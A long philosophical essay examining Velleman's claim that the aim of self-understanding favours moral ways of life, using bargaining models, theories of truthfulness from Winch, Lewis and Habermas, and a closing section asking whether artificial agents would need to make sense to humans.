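Velleman also argues that coordination favours arrangements that are good for everyone involved. He takes his example from David Hume, who described two men rowing a boat to show that people can follow a convention without having promised each other anything. Each man has one oar. If one of them eases off to save his strength, the boat turns in a circle, so he gains nothing by shirking, and they have to do equal work. (David Lewis assumed that they also had to keep time, but Velleman notes that they needn't if both oars do the same amount of work.) Each man wants to row hard enough to arrive but not so hard that he wears himself out. If some level of effort obviously suits them both, they will settle on it without discussing it.

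Two people carrying a sofa have to lift their ends equally fast and equally high. If there is an obvious degree of force that gets the job done without straining anyone's back, they will settle on it. Velleman thinks a way of life forms like this on a larger scale. Nobody manages the process, so people converge on what stands out, which is what they all prefer. The result should therefore favour mutual benefit over mutual harm.

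The argument works very well for rowing boats, but Velleman himself mentions cases in which it fails. On a tandem bicycle, each rider is tempted to let the other do the pedalling, and people hoisting a sofa with a block and tackle can slack off in the same way. A good deal of life together is like the tandem. The dishes get clean whichever flatmate washes them, and a flatmate who never washes them is easy to interpret. The rower does his share mainly because his boat has an oar on each side, rather than because he needs to be understood.

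The rowers' coordination also affects nobody else. If the two people carrying the sofa are stealing it, they will lift just as evenly and both benefit, but at the owner's expense. So even where coordination does favour mutual benefit, the benefit goes to the people who are coordinating.

### Recognising persons

The burglars avoid the owner, but most people have to deal with one another face to face. In *Interacting*, the third chapter of *How We Get Along*, Velleman (2009) asks what difference it should make to a rational agent that another person is rational too. Suppose a landlord is talking to a tenant who is behind with the rent. According to decision theory, the landlord should work out what she will do, given what she expects him to do, and then choose whatever serves him best. According to Kant, he must never treat her merely as a means. Velleman argues that the landlord should regard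 her as a fellow improviser. Both are trying to make sense of themselves and each other, and each knows that the other is doing so.

In the introduction to *Foundations*, Velleman calls the capacity that makes such dealings possible objective self-awareness. It is, roughly, awareness of oneself as someone others can also be aware of. A child has it when he lies in bed and knows that his parents know he is there. Velleman thinks it is an essential element of being a person, and perhaps the essential one. He argues that many of the attitudes by which people value persons are directed at it. If so, people who interact already have to notice in each other what makes them valuable as persons, and he takes this as a reason to expect their communities to develop recognisably moral reasons.

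But one can notice a person's self-awareness without valuing it. A guard who humiliates a prisoner by making him crawl in front of the other prisoners relies on the man's awareness of how he looks to them. Blackmailers and people who want revenge also have to recognise others as persons. The argument therefore also needs the premise that people who recognise one another's self-awareness will mostly respond with something like respect. This may well be true, especially of people who want company, but it is a claim about what human beings tend to feel.

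### Universality, transparency and mutuality

The last of Velleman's grounds concerns the form of a shared way of life, not its content. Hazlett quotes *How We Get Along* as saying that rational pressures "favor ways of life structured by universality, transparency, and mutuality". Velleman derives these features from what makes people easy to understand, though they sound Kantian and he calls his view a "Kinda Kantian metaethics".

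Universality means treating like cases alike. In the chapter *Theory*, Velleman writes that people make their way of life more intelligible when their shared evaluations follow recognisable kinds and "avoid unnecessary exceptions". If villagers pity anyone who loses a house to fire, a stranger can soon learn whom they pity. If they make an exception for left-handed people, he has to learn that too, and he will wonder why they make it.

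Transparency means acting so that others can see what one is doing and why. Velleman's reason for favouring it is the one behind his preference for honest improvisation, that two stories are harder to keep up than one. (Whether people could communicate at all without a norm of truthfulness is a separate question.)

Mutuality means that people adjust to one another, each knowing that the other is doing the same. Velleman says that people converge on ways of acting that others can recognize as what people do to be understood in that way. A carpet seller names a high price, expecting her customer to hear it as an opening bid. He offers half, expecting her to know that he understood this. Each can make an absurd offer without offending the other because both know what haggling is.

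Kant would want more than this. A hereditary caste system can treat everyone in a caste alike, its members can be open about it, and a high-caste man and a low-caste man who meet on a narrow path can each know what the other expects. Universality in Velleman's sense rules out only unnecessary exceptions, and people who believe in caste think their distinctions are necessary. Velleman could reply that such beliefs are usually false, and that people who hold them will keep running into evidence that people in other castes are much like them. That evidence would give them some reason to doubt the system. But this reply depends on human beings being alike and noticing it, and people have often failed to notice it for centuries.

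### How weak the conclusion is meant to be

Velleman doesn't claim that these considerations make immorality irrational. In the introduction to *How We Get Along*, Velleman (2009) compares people's everyday ways of getting along to topsoil over the bedrock of practical reason and human nature. In this picture, morality can't grow directly from the rock. Rationality supports morality "at one remove", through the ways of getting along, and he concedes that this makes morality's foundations less secure than rationalists usually say.

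Velleman's view differs from both Kant's and Williams's. Suppose the landlord is thinking of evicting his tenant in midwinter and feels nothing for her. For Kant, he is irrational if he does wrong. Williams thought that a reason has to engage a motive that a person already has or could reach by sound deliberation, so if nothing in the landlord responds to her situation, he may have no reason to spare her. Velleman accepts Williams's premise but thinks that everyone who can have reasons at all shares one motive, the drive toward self-understanding. The landlord therefore has a stake in doing what makes sense. Over time, people like him are under some pressure to develop a way of life in which evicting people in midwinter doesn't make sense, though he may still evict her and make perfectly good sense.

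In *Special Issue VII* of the journal *Abstracta* (Clark, Schapiro and colleagues, 2014), Phil Clark points out that the shared motive Velleman relies on allows for reasons that hold for everyone but doesn't guarantee any. What would help the landlord understand himself might always depend on what he happens to want. Clark reads the book's early chapters as arguing that groups who keep trying to make sense will develop moral ways of getting along "in the very long run".

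*Foundations* makes a different claim, that ways of life tend by their very nature to be recognisably moral, "however horrifically or appallingly so". Slaveholders in the American South admired courage and hospitality and expected one another to keep promises, but they also bought and sold people. Their way of life was recognisably moral, and Velleman's theory allows an outsider to say so and still be appalled by it.

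This standard is low and imprecise. Velleman says only that moralities are a family of mores that resemble one another, so it is hard to say what a community without one would look like. Yet he claims that every community necessarily has a recognisably moral way of life. His arguments about rowers and human nature concern what people tend to do, so at most they show that an amoral community is very unlikely. The claim in *How We Get Along* that practical reason pushes ways of life in a moral direction is more interesting, because one can ask what produces this push.

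### Dividing ten units

The rowers had one level of effort that suited them both, but people often want to reach an agreement and disagree about which one. Suppose two people find something worth 10 units, and each must say how much of it they want without hearing the other's answer. Each may demand 4, 5 or 6 units. If the demands total 10 or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. Economists call this a Nash demand game, after the mathematician John Nash.

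In the table, A's share comes first.

| | B demands 4 | B demands 5 | B demands 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A demands 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 5 | 4, 6 |
| A demands 5 | 5, 4 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| A demands 6 | 6, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If both demand 5, neither can gain by changing. A person who asked for 4 would get 4, and one who asked for 6 would get nothing. But the same is true if A demands 4 and B demands 6. A would get nothing by asking for 5, and B would lose a unit by asking for the same. The reverse, with 6 for A and 4 for B, is stable for the same reason. All three divisions use up the whole ten units, so no other division is better for both people.

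A custom could establish any of the three. If the older person always takes 6 and the younger takes 4, both know what to ask for, and each understands the other's demand because it follows the custom. They are as intelligible to each other as two people who always split things evenly. The need for mutual intelligibility therefore gives them a reason to have some custom, but not to choose the fair one.

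Velleman might answer that an even split stands out. That is plausible for two strangers who can see no difference between them. But he argued that a level of effort stands out to the rowers because both men obviously prefer it. Here A prefers 6–4 and B prefers 4–6, so an even split has to stand out for some other reason, perhaps because it is simple or because people care about fairness. If one person is older, richer or male, a rule that gives that person more may stand out just as clearly.

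Sanctions don't favour the fair split either. In a note, Velleman says that penalties for nonconformists encourage people to converge on whatever they would prefer as a rule. In the game they have no shared preference about the rule, and a penalty can entrench a bad one. Suppose the custom is that everyone asks for 4, which wastes two units each time. Without a penalty the custom won't last, because anyone whose partner asks for 4 can ask for 6 and get it. With a fine of 3 for asking for more than 4, that person would keep only 6 − 3 = 3, so the custom holds, although both people would be better off if they both asked for 5.

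### Bargaining between two groups

The philosopher Cailin O'Connor has studied how customs like these develop between social groups, including in her book *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019). In her models, many people meet in pairs and bargain, often in a game like the one above. Each person belongs to one of two groups, can see which group the other person belongs to, and can make different demands of insiders and outsiders. People learn in simple ways, for instance by copying members of their own group who are doing well. In the basic models, the groups are equal in strength, intelligence and size, and nobody is prejudiced.

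Unfair customs still appear regularly. Dealings between the groups can settle into an even split or into one group always getting more, depending on what people demanded at the start and on luck.

The same game works differently if people can't tell each other apart. They may all come to demand 5, or they can get stuck with about two-thirds of them demanding 4 and a third demanding 6. A person who demands 4 then always gets 4, and one who demands 6 gets it two-thirds of the time, which also averages 4. Demanding 5 would average only 3.3, so nobody has a reason to change. This arrangement is wasteful, because one meeting in nine is between two people who both demand 6 and get nothing. It is also confusing, because nobody knows what the next person will demand.

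Visible groups remove the confusion. If people in green hats always demand 6 from people in blue hats, and people in blue hats always ask them for 4, everyone can see from the hats what will happen, and no meeting between the groups ends with nothing. But people in blue hats now get 4 for life. This is awkward for Velleman, because the hats help people understand one another, which is what he thinks mores are for. People who need to read one another quickly even have some reason to make such differences easier to see.

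O'Connor has also developed an explanation, first proposed by Justin Bruner, of why minorities might do badly even if no one intends it. Suppose all three demands are equally common at first. Then asking for 4 earns 4, asking for 5 earns 3.3 on average, and asking for 6 earns 2, so people learn to be cautious. Members of a small minority meet outsiders all the time, while members of the majority rarely do, so the minority learns caution sooner. If more than five-sixths of the minority come to ask for 4 and the rest ask for 5, a member of the majority does best by demanding 6. The minority's faster learning has then left it worse off, which Bruner and O'Connor call the cultural Red King effect. Under other assumptions, learning fast can be an advantage.

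These models are very simple: nobody in them talks, goes on strike or minds being treated unfairly. They show that unfair customs *could* arise without prejudice or force, not that actual ones did. Real people often do mind unfairness, and adding this to the models would make an even split more likely. But the cause would then be the dislike of unfairness rather than the aim of mutual intelligibility, since people in the models who don't care about fairness understand each other just as well.

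### Traditional roles, settled racists and misers

If people have grown up with an unfair custom, the aim of making sense may even count against giving it up. Hazlett contrasts Velleman with the philosopher Charles Taylor, who associated the modern ideal of being true to oneself with social progress. Hazlett argues that Velleman's version has conservative implications, because practical reason never requires people to change in ways that wouldn't make sense given how they now see themselves. He takes Velleman to accept that if we can't make "good, honest sense of ourselves" without traditional gender roles, we shouldn't give them up. The same reasoning seems to apply to the racist at the drinking fountain.

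Sarkissian finds conservatism in well-functioning moralities, and this is the same tendency in whole communities. If people changed their shared types of action too fast, they could no longer understand one another. He notes that this is a familiar complaint between generations.

Hazlett's racist wouldn't make more sense by improving, and Rees argues that some people may become more intelligible, to themselves and to others, by becoming more vicious. One can imagine a miser who underpays his workers, reuses teabags and gives his children nothing, but leaves large tips in one particular café. Neither he nor anyone who knows him can explain the tips. If he stopped leaving them, he would be a consistent miser, and he and others would find him easier to understand. Requiring him to make sense to others as well as to himself therefore doesn't solve the problem.

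### Can people reform and still make sense?

Velleman can reply that few people are as consistent as these examples suggest. Suppose a woman of the despised race looked after Hazlett's racist in childhood, and the racist still goes to her for comfort. The racist's affection for this woman makes her contempt for the race harder to understand. In the *Abstracta* symposium, Velleman argues similarly that a disgusting joke isn't funny, because disgust dampens laughter and so laughing at the joke makes less sense. Justin D'Arms objects that the joke might be both funny and disgusting, and that one response can make another less intelligible without showing that the other is unmerited. On his view, the racist's affection could make her contempt less intelligible without showing that the contempt is a mistake.

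A conflict between attitudes also doesn't determine how a person will resolve it. The racist could give up her contempt, but she could also stop visiting her old nurse. In 1852 Frederick Douglass attacked American slavery by appealing to the Declaration of Independence, which says that all men are created equal. Five years later, in the Dred Scott case, Chief Justice Roger Taney argued that the Declaration didn't include black people, because many of its signers owned slaves and would otherwise have been flagrantly inconsistent. Both men removed the inconsistency between the Declaration and slavery, but some people never resolve such conflicts. According to D'Arms, Velleman himself thinks that a woman who had a child too young may sensibly judge that she shouldn't have had it without wishing that she hadn't, even though the two attitudes conflict.

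A second reply is that people don't have to know in advance what will make sense. Velleman calls practical reasoning an experimental discipline, because people find clearer and more coherent ways of living only by trying them out. Hazlett notes that he even allows an "initial period of inauthentic pretense". A man who has always thought of child care as women's work might take a year off with his baby, feel like an impostor for the first few months, and then come to see himself as simply a father looking after his son. This is a good answer to the worry that the theory leaves people no room to change. But a recruit to a violent gang also pretends at first, and he too may find that it comes to feel natural. Experimenting shows people which ways of living they can live with, and these may not be moral.

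Velleman's third reply is that people can often find reasons for reform inside their own way of life. Female circumcision, for instance, may violate other mores of the Kikuyu. Something like this can happen in the bargaining game. Suppose women always get 4 and men 6 when they bargain with each other, but men split evenly among themselves. Everyone in the community already knows what it is to ask for half, so a woman who demands 5 from a man is intelligible to him, even if he is furious.

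At first she gets nothing for it, because he is still demanding 6. If a share *q* of women demand 5 while the rest go on asking for 4, a man who demands 6 gets it only from the rest, so on average he gets 6(1 − *q*). A man who demands 5 always gets 5. Men therefore do better by changing when

6(1 − *q*) < 5, that is, when *q* > 1/6.

So if a little over a sixth of women hold out, men have a selfish reason to give way. The women's position is harder, because a woman who demands 5 does better than one who asks for 4 only when fewer than a fifth of men still demand 6. Until then, women who hold out lose 4 units every time they meet a man who demands 6, and the women who don't hold out will share the gains.

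Reform from inside a way of life is therefore possible on Velleman's account, and he is right that intelligibility doesn't prevent it here. But wanting to be understood doesn't explain why any woman would be the first to ask for more than 4, since she was already easy to understand when she asked for 4. She has to want more for herself, or be angry at getting less than a man would, or care about the women who come after her. People who want a less equal split can also find reasons inside a way of life. If men and women split evenly but eldest sons take more than their brothers, men have a precedent for demanding 6.

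### Where the moral content comes from

Changing the premises one at a time can show which of them favours morality. Some hypothetical creatures might need to understand each other as much as humans do, but enjoy watching others get hurt and hardly mind being hurt themselves. They too would develop shared ways of acting. For example, they might hold a spring festival every year at which everyone pushed somebody down the temple steps. They would know exactly what each push meant, and they could coordinate on the practice to everyone's satisfaction. They would understand one another very well, but their way of life would be cruel by human standards.

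Creatures with ordinary human likes and dislikes who could read each other's minds without effort wouldn't need shared ways of acting in order to be understood. They would still comfort their friends, resent people who hurt them, and row evenly if they wanted to get across the lake. They would probably have something like a morality, though perhaps with fewer rules about manners.

So the moral content of step 5 seems to come from the assumptions about human preferences, with some help from situations like the rowing boat, in which the parties want the same thing and can't cheat. Clark makes a related point in his note. The argument for pro-moral practical reason could succeed, he says, even if all reasons rested on desires that people just happen to have, because the drive toward self-understanding might gradually shape those desires to favour acting morally. That would support Velleman's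 claim about human communities, but it would leave him without an argument that the aim of intelligibility has moral consequences for agents whose desires started out very different from ours.

Velleman has an answer in the last lines of his chapter, where he expects conversation between communities to lead to recognisably moral progress because the need for mutual intelligibility "has its source in our sociality". Human beings want to be understood because they want to live together, so the two thought experiments may be unfair to him in separating the need from its source. People who want one another's company do have a reason to be decent to one another, and this is probably the best support for step 5. But that support comes from the wish for company, which is one more human preference and a selective one, as it was for the slaveholders, who were sociable with each other.

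The need to be understood favours general rules over whims, and rules that everyone knows over secret ones. If people already want to treat each other fairly, such rules help them rely on one another. They also help a man who gets 6 to keep getting it, because the woman he bargains with knows what he will ask for and what she will get if she asks for more than 4.

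## Norms that any community of communicators might need

If people in green hats always take 6 units and people in blue hats always take 4, everybody knows what to expect, so a community can apparently be unfair without its members becoming harder to understand. It is less obvious that a community could be thoroughly dishonest. Velleman says only that honesty is simpler than deception, but other philosophers have argued that no group could communicate unless its members generally told the truth. If they are right, at least one norm, truthfulness, holds in every community that has a language.

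### Winch on truth-telling

As Hertzberg explains in *Philosophy as the Art of Disagreement*, the British philosopher Peter Winch argued in "Nature and Convention" (1959–60) that some aspects of morality, such as truthfulness, can't be conventions because any possible convention presupposes them. Winch was answering Karl Popper, who thought that norms of behaviour are akin to decisions and that justice is therefore entirely conventional.

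Winch considered two ways in which a society might lack a norm of truth-telling. In one, people regularly say the opposite of what they believe. A child there would hear "it's raining" on dry days and learn to use it that way. The words would have changed their meaning, and people would be telling the truth again. In the other, what people say has no connection with what they believe. Nobody could then learn what the words meant, so there would be no language to lie in. Winch concluded that it would be "nonsense" to call truth-telling a social convention if that meant a human society could exist without generally adhering to it.

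MacIntyre (1994), in *Truthfulness, Lies, and Moral Philosophers*, agrees with Winch, but distinguishes between two rules that children learn. Parents teach one explicitly, usually after catching a child in a lie. This rule varies from culture to culture and often allows exceptions. The other rule, that one should assert something only if it is true, has no exceptions in any language. Children pick it up by learning to speak, because to assert something is to assert it as true. Liars depend on this rule too, since a lie works only if the hearer assumes that the speaker is following it. MacIntyre adds that even habitual liars tell the truth far more often than they lie.

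The rule that comes with language sets a standard for assertions, much as checkmate does for moves in chess. Suppose a murderer asks a woman which way his victim ran, and she tells him the wrong street. Her answer fails as an assertion, but that doesn't settle whether she did anything wrong. Samuel Johnson, whom MacIntyre quotes, thought that one may lie to the murderer but not to a sick man to spare him alarm. Someone could reject Johnson's view about the sick man and still share his understanding of what an assertion is.

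Another objection to Winch's argument came from the philosopher R. F. Holland, who said that the needs of a shared language can't explain why some people feel the demand for truth so strongly that they will risk all their prospects for it. A civil servant who ruins her career by refusing to sign a false report surely doesn't think that signing it would make English unusable. Hertzberg reports that Winch conceded the point and admitted he had been wrong to think his argument was enough to make truthfulness "a moral virtue in any possible human society". Winch still held that what a person can find important depends partly on her society's institutions.

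In "Understanding a Primitive Society", Winch also suggested that all human societies must have notions of birth, death and sexual relations. He called these limiting notions because they shape what people understand by a human life. The institutions that deal with them vary enormously. A visitor who wants to understand a society's morality can use the limiting notions to decide which subjects to look at, but not to predict what its members permit.

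### Lewis on truthfulness and trust

In "Languages and Language" (1975), David Lewis explains a population's use of one language rather than another partly by a convention of truthfulness in that language. A convention in Lewis's sense needs an alternative that would have served as well. When a call is cut off, for example, either person could be the one to ring back. Truthfulness in general seems to have no such alternative, because people couldn't just as well agree to tell each other falsehoods, but a population could have been truthful in a different language.

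Lewis treats a language as a pairing of sentences with meanings. Nearly all possible pairings have no speakers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a population uses a particular language when its members are truthful and trusting in it. People are truthful in Danish if they utter a Danish sentence only if they believe what it means in Danish. They are trusting in Danish if they believe what the Danish sentences they hear mean. Danes expect this of one another, which gives each of them a reason to do the same. The practice is a convention because they could have been truthful and trusting in Dutch instead.

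Lewis said, however, that being truthful in whatever language one's neighbours use "neither is a convention nor depends on convention" (quoted by MacIntyre). His reason, according to Wilson and Sperber (2012) in *Truthfulness and relevance*, is that people have no alternative regularity they would prefer if everyone conformed to it. So Lewis and Winch agree that truthfulness in general isn't a convention, and Winch can still accept that speaking Danish is one.

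Winch and Lewis differ over what keeps people truthful. For Winch, a group that has a language must already be generally truthful, whatever its members want. For Lewis, people's mutual expectations and their interest in communication lead each of them to conform. These give a horse dealer an excellent reason to use the word "sound" as other people do, but much less reason to admit that his horse is lame, since he wants the buyer to understand the word but be mistaken about the horse.

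Some people objected to Lewis that truthfulness is really a social contract, a practice that decent people keep up out of fairness because they benefit when others do. Lewis agreed that it is a social contract among decent people, but saw no reason why it couldn't also be a convention. Someone who wants to treat others fairly may for that reason prefer to be truthful when others are. But her fairness comes from her decency, and a group of people who cared only about being understood could have the same convention.

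Wilson and Sperber doubt that people follow any convention or maxim of truthfulness in what they say. A man who tells a visitor that the station is five minutes away, when the walk takes six and a half, has said something false, but the visitor won't mind unless the extra time makes her miss her train. Hearers expect speakers to inform them and not to mislead them, and what a speaker communicates often differs from the literal meaning of his sentence. Wilson and Sperber think that relevance explains this better than a norm of truthfulness does. If they are right, a community of communicators needs a norm against misleading people, which is also closer to what most people mean by honesty. A tenant who hasn't paid the rent can mislead his landlord by truthfully saying that he went to the bank this morning.

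Simpson (1992), in *Lying, Liars and Language*, similarly argues that a liar both says something deliberately untruthful and insincerely invites the hearer's trust. On this definition, an actor isn't lying when he says that he is the Prince of Denmark, and Russian *vranyo* is at most a borderline case, since the teller doesn't quite expect anyone to believe him. Communities can therefore accept a good deal of recognised untruth without weakening the trust that Winch and Lewis think a language needs.

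### How much lying can communication survive?

Imagine an island whose ferry runs on half of all days, in no particular pattern. People at the harbour tell people inland whether it is running, and they misreport a share *q* of the time, whether or not it is running. A hearer who trusts the report is right 1 − *q* of the time. When the report is that the ferry is running, the chance that this is so is

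½(1 − *q*) / [½(1 − *q*) + ½*q*] = 1 − *q*.

A report that the ferry isn't running has the same chance of being true. A hearer who always believes the opposite of what she hears is right whenever the report is false.

| Share of misreports (*q*) | Trusting hearer is right | Hearer who reverses the report is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 30% | 70% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
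| 70% | 30% | 70% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

The report is worthless to the hearer only when *q* is exactly ½. Above that, someone who knows *q* can believe the opposite of the report, and when *q* is 1 she is always right. Lewis could say that when *q* is 1, the harbour people are perfectly truthful in a language in which "it's running" means that the ferry isn't running. Winch was right about both of his imaginary societies, which are the cases where *q* is 1 and where it is ½.

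People can lie a great deal and still communicate, though, as long as they misreport less than half the time. If they misreport three times in ten, a trusting hearer is right 70 per cent of the time. If she asks three people who misreport independently and believes the majority, she is right about 78 per cent of the time, and with eleven people about 92 per cent. (Their misreports wouldn't be independent if they shared a motive for lying.) Someone who lied to his neighbours three times in ten would be known as a liar almost anywhere, but they would still learn something from listening to him.

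The numbers are less generous to liars if the two states aren't equally likely. Suppose that the ferry runs nine days in ten, and the harbour people misreport a fifth of the time. When they say that it isn't running, the chance that this is true is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31.

A woman who minds a wasted walk as much as a missed ferry should still set off for the harbour. Trusting reports would help her decide only if *q*, the proportion that are lies, were below 0.1. So people need more honesty from each other about unlikely events, which are often the ones most worth reporting. Even so, she could benefit from listening to people who lied in one of every twelve reports.

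Communication can withstand more false reports when a question has more than two possible answers. Suppose a market is held each week in one of ten villages, chosen at random, and liars name one of the wrong villages at random. The village a speaker names is then the best guess until *q*, the share of reports that are false, reaches 0.9. If four in five reports are false, the market is in the named village 20 per cent of the time and in each of the others about 9 per cent of the time.

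Real liars rarely lie at random. The harbour people might be honest about the ferry but lie whenever somebody asked what they had paid for fish. The people inland would soon stop believing them about fish but would still understand every word, because they had learned the words "three pounds" from honest conversations about other things. A language needs enough truthfulness for people to learn and maintain its meanings, but honest talk about some subjects can supply the meanings people use to lie about others.

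We also judge the morality of each lie separately. Suppose a man at the harbour has told the truth for thirty years, and then tells a sick woman he dislikes that the ferry to the hospital isn't running. His lie makes almost no difference to *q*, and the practice of truth-telling will survive it. A defender of Winch could say that the man relies on a practice that he couldn't want everyone to treat as he does. That is true, but it is Kant's objection to lying, and it needs the further premise that one may not make an exception of oneself.

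### Habermas and the claims people make in speaking

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas hopes to derive something more demanding than truthfulness from communication. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), he imagines a professor asking a student for a glass of water during a seminar. The student can object that the nearest tap is too far away to get back before class ends, that he has no right to treat her like an employee, or that he only wants to make her look bad in front of the others. Habermas thinks that people who speak to reach an understanding always make three corresponding claims: that what they say or take for granted is true, that they are right to say it in the circumstances, and that they are sincere. He thinks they also undertake to defend these claims if anyone challenges them.

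In "Discourse Ethics" (1983) Habermas uses this account of speech to derive a principle for justifying norms. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Speech aimed at understanding is basic, and speech that aims only at getting something out of the hearer depends on it.
2. People who speak to reach an understanding claim truth, rightness and sincerity.
3. If someone disputes a claim to rightness, the two sides can restore real agreement only by arguing, without threats or tricks.
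4. Anyone who argues seriously presupposes that all who can speak may take part, question any claim, introduce any claim and express their needs, and that nobody may coerce them out of doing so.
5. Someone who presupposes this, and who knows what it is to justify a norm, must accept that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could freely accept its foreseeable consequences for everyone's interests.

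Habermas calls the principle in the last step the principle of universalisation. For the fourth step he draws on his colleague Karl-Otto Apel, who argued that people who deny the rules of argument contradict themselves by arguing. For example, "I finally convinced her by lying to her" sounds odd, because convincing someone, unlike talking her into something, seems to involve letting her judge the reasons for herself.

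The first step is open to the same doubt as Winch's argument. The con artist depends on a practice in which most people mean what they say, so he couldn't exist if everyone were like him. But it doesn't follow that he is committed to the norms of that practice, any more than a fare dodger is committed to paying because the trains need other passengers' fares.

Kantian assumptions enter in the last two steps. Kant asked people to test a maxim by considering whether they could will it as a law for everybody. Habermas keeps the test but wants the people concerned to carry it out together, since someone working alone may misjudge what others need. Some landowners deciding whether to fence a common where villagers graze their sheep might listen to each other patiently, without bullying anybody. If they want to reach the right answer, they also have a reason to consider the villagers' objections,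 because whether an objection is good doesn't depend on who makes it. But they can consider an objection without supposing that the villagers' interests matter as much as their own. To get from open-minded argument to a principle that protects everybody's interests, Habermas needs the idea that people owe a justification to everyone a norm affects.

Two philosophers sympathetic to Habermas pressed this point. Albrecht Wellmer observed that obligations of rationality concern arguments, whoever makes them, and so differ from moral obligations, which concern people regardless of how good their arguments are. Seyla Benhabib argued that the rules in the fourth step already contain substantial moral ideals of equal respect and reciprocity. If she is right, Habermas may well have described what modern egalitarians take for granted when they argue, but he hasn't derived their morality from communication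 alone.

Rules for arguing may also fail to settle how people should act when they aren't arguing. A judge can give both sides an equal hearing and then go home and bully his family. Habermas had himself raised this objection against others, including Apel, who tried to derive basic moral norms directly from the presuppositions of argument. He replies that he derives only a principle for testing norms, and leaves it to the people concerned to test their actual norms. A norm against bullying one's family is about conduct at home, so if it passes the test, it applies to the judge at home.

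This reply is fair about the content of norms, but it doesn't explain why the judge should do what he agrees is justified. Habermas concedes that recognising a norm as justified motivates people only weakly, and that a morality like his needs a way of life that will "meet it halfway", with suitable upbringing and institutions. He also says that even a sceptic who refuses to argue at all can't, without losing his sanity or his life, withdraw for long from everyday dealings in which people make claims and accept or reject them. That may be so, but the judge hasn't withdrawn from such dealings, since he talks to his family every evening.

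### Truthful to whom?

According to Thucydides, around 424 BC the Spartans invited the helots, the subject people who farmed their land, to pick out those who had served Sparta best in war, so that these men could be freed. The helots chose about two thousand, who put on garlands and went round the temples in celebration. Soon afterwards the Spartans secretly killed them.

Spartans could have been honest with one another throughout. Suppose that they always told each other the truth and always lied to helots, but spoke to each other nineteen times as often as they spoke to helots. Only one statement in twenty would have been a lie, and their language would still have worked very well. The trick also required the victims to understand the offer and trust the people who made it, so the Spartans needed a reputation for meaning what they said, at least until that day.

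Groups often decide deliberately whom they owe honesty. MacIntyre mentions lies that various societies have permitted or even required to protect a household or community from religious persecutors, witches or the tax collectors of a foreign power. Clement of Alexandria thought that Christians could tell untruths to shield their community from persecutors. Some of these lies seem admirable, but slaveholders could also use a rule that allows people to deceive outsiders for their community's sake.

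Winch's defenders can reply that the boundary of a language isn't the boundary of a tribe. MacIntyre says that, for truth in assertion, we stand in the same relation to foreigners as to our neighbours. A lie to a helot was still a lie, regardless of his status. But this is again the standard that comes with making assertions, and the Spartans could acknowledge it while they deceived him.

Habermas has a better answer, because his principle requires the consent of everyone affected, and no helot would have consented. His view that claims to be right extend beyond the speaker's own community, which Kauppinen used against Velleman, supports the same answer. But the Spartans killed helots secretly and justified the killing, if at all, only among themselves. The objection that they should have justified it to the helots too requires the premise about what people owe to each person, which the landowners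 lacked.

A Kantian can avoid the problem of deciding whom it is wrong to lie to. On the view that MacIntyre finds in Kant and his predecessors, a lie is above all an offence against reason, including the liar's own, so it doesn't matter whom he lies to. The drawback is that the rule also forbids lying to murderers and persecutors. And the rule no longer depends on what a group needs in order to communicate, since communities have communicated well while lying to their enemies.

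Winch wrote in an early book that social life is more like a conversation than like the interaction of physical forces. In a preface he added some thirty years later, which Hertzberg quotes, he regretted not asking what part deceit, blackmail, emotional bullying and "punches on the nose" play in an exchange of ideas. He also wrote about how fragile the ethical and cultural conditions for such an exchange are. A general norm of truth-telling evidently wasn't enough to secure them.

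Velleman avoids several of these difficulties by claiming less. He thinks every community needs charity and generosity, but he doesn't count them as moral norms. This puts him close to Winch's view after the concession to Holland, that a norm can be indispensable for understanding people without being a virtue. Velleman's norms also hold only among people who need to deal with one another.

That limit doesn't quite fit the Spartans, who dealt with helots every day and depended on their labour. They had to interpret the helots and, for most purposes, make themselves understood. But they needed the helots' obedience more than their recognition, and servants may be more obedient to a master they find alarming and hard to read than to one they understand. The Spartans were, if anything, rather good at interpreting the helots charitably. Thucydides says that they expected the men who came forward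 first to be the proudest and most likely to rebel, which is probably what they would have thought about themselves.

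## Whether an artificial agent would need to make sense to humans

The Spartans could rely on the helots to dislike hunger, fear death and want their freedom, but people may not be able to assume anything similar about an artificial agent. Several steps of Velleman's argument depend on human likes and dislikes, or on a human wish for company, so they don't automatically apply to such an agent. The aim of making sense might apply, since Velleman attributes it to everything that acts. But this would reassure people only if the agent had to make sense to *them*, and if doing so kept it from pursuing the goals they fear. An agent might satisfy the aim by making sense only to other machines, or it might make perfect sense to humans and still do them great harm.

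### Pursuing goals without being an "agent"

Suppose a program runs a container port. It assigns cranes, bids for lorries and makes a new plan when a ship is late. It never compares what it is about to do with a conception of itself, so on Velleman's theory it doesn't act. The harbour master may wonder why this matters if the program still moves the containers.

David Enoch based an objection to constitutivism on a similar character. In "Agency, Shmagency" (2006) he imagined someone who grants that he may not be an agent without a certain aim, but is content to be a "shmagent", which is very similar to an agent but lacks the aim. Enoch argued that just as the aim of checkmate gives a person reasons only if she has some reason to play chess, the aim of agency gives reasons only to someone who has a reason to be an agent. Constitutivists can't derive that further reason from the nature of agency,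 so Enoch concluded that their theory can't fully account for norms.

Velleman replies that nobody can step outside agency to ask whether to take part in it. Someone who asks why he should be an agent wants a reason, and only agents are subject to reasons. *Inescapability and the Analysis of Agency* (Clark 2014) quotes Velleman as saying that without the aim of self-understanding we would be "exempt from the force of reasons altogether". Enoch discussed the replies in *Shmagency Revisited* (2011), calling Velleman's the most prominent and comparing his own challenge to scepticism about knowledge. The comparison helps Enoch because a sceptic's argument can raise a real problem even if nobody could live as a sceptic.

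Velleman's reply works fairly well for a human being, who can hardly help looking for reasons, but not for the port program, which doesn't ask why it should be an agent. If the program lacks the aim, Velleman's view exempts it from reasons, as it would a flood, but that doesn't make people who live near the port any safer. An engineer might actually build a shmagent, which Enoch used to test a theory about norms.

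People who write about artificial agents often use "agent" in a sense that would include a system that didn't make sense to humans. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) discusses a traditional view on which an agent's desires and beliefs cause its intentional actions, as when someone reaches for a cup because she wants coffee. The paper's own account doesn't require agents to have mental states like those of humans. This sense is probably more useful to governments and companies, since they have to deal with whatever such systems do.

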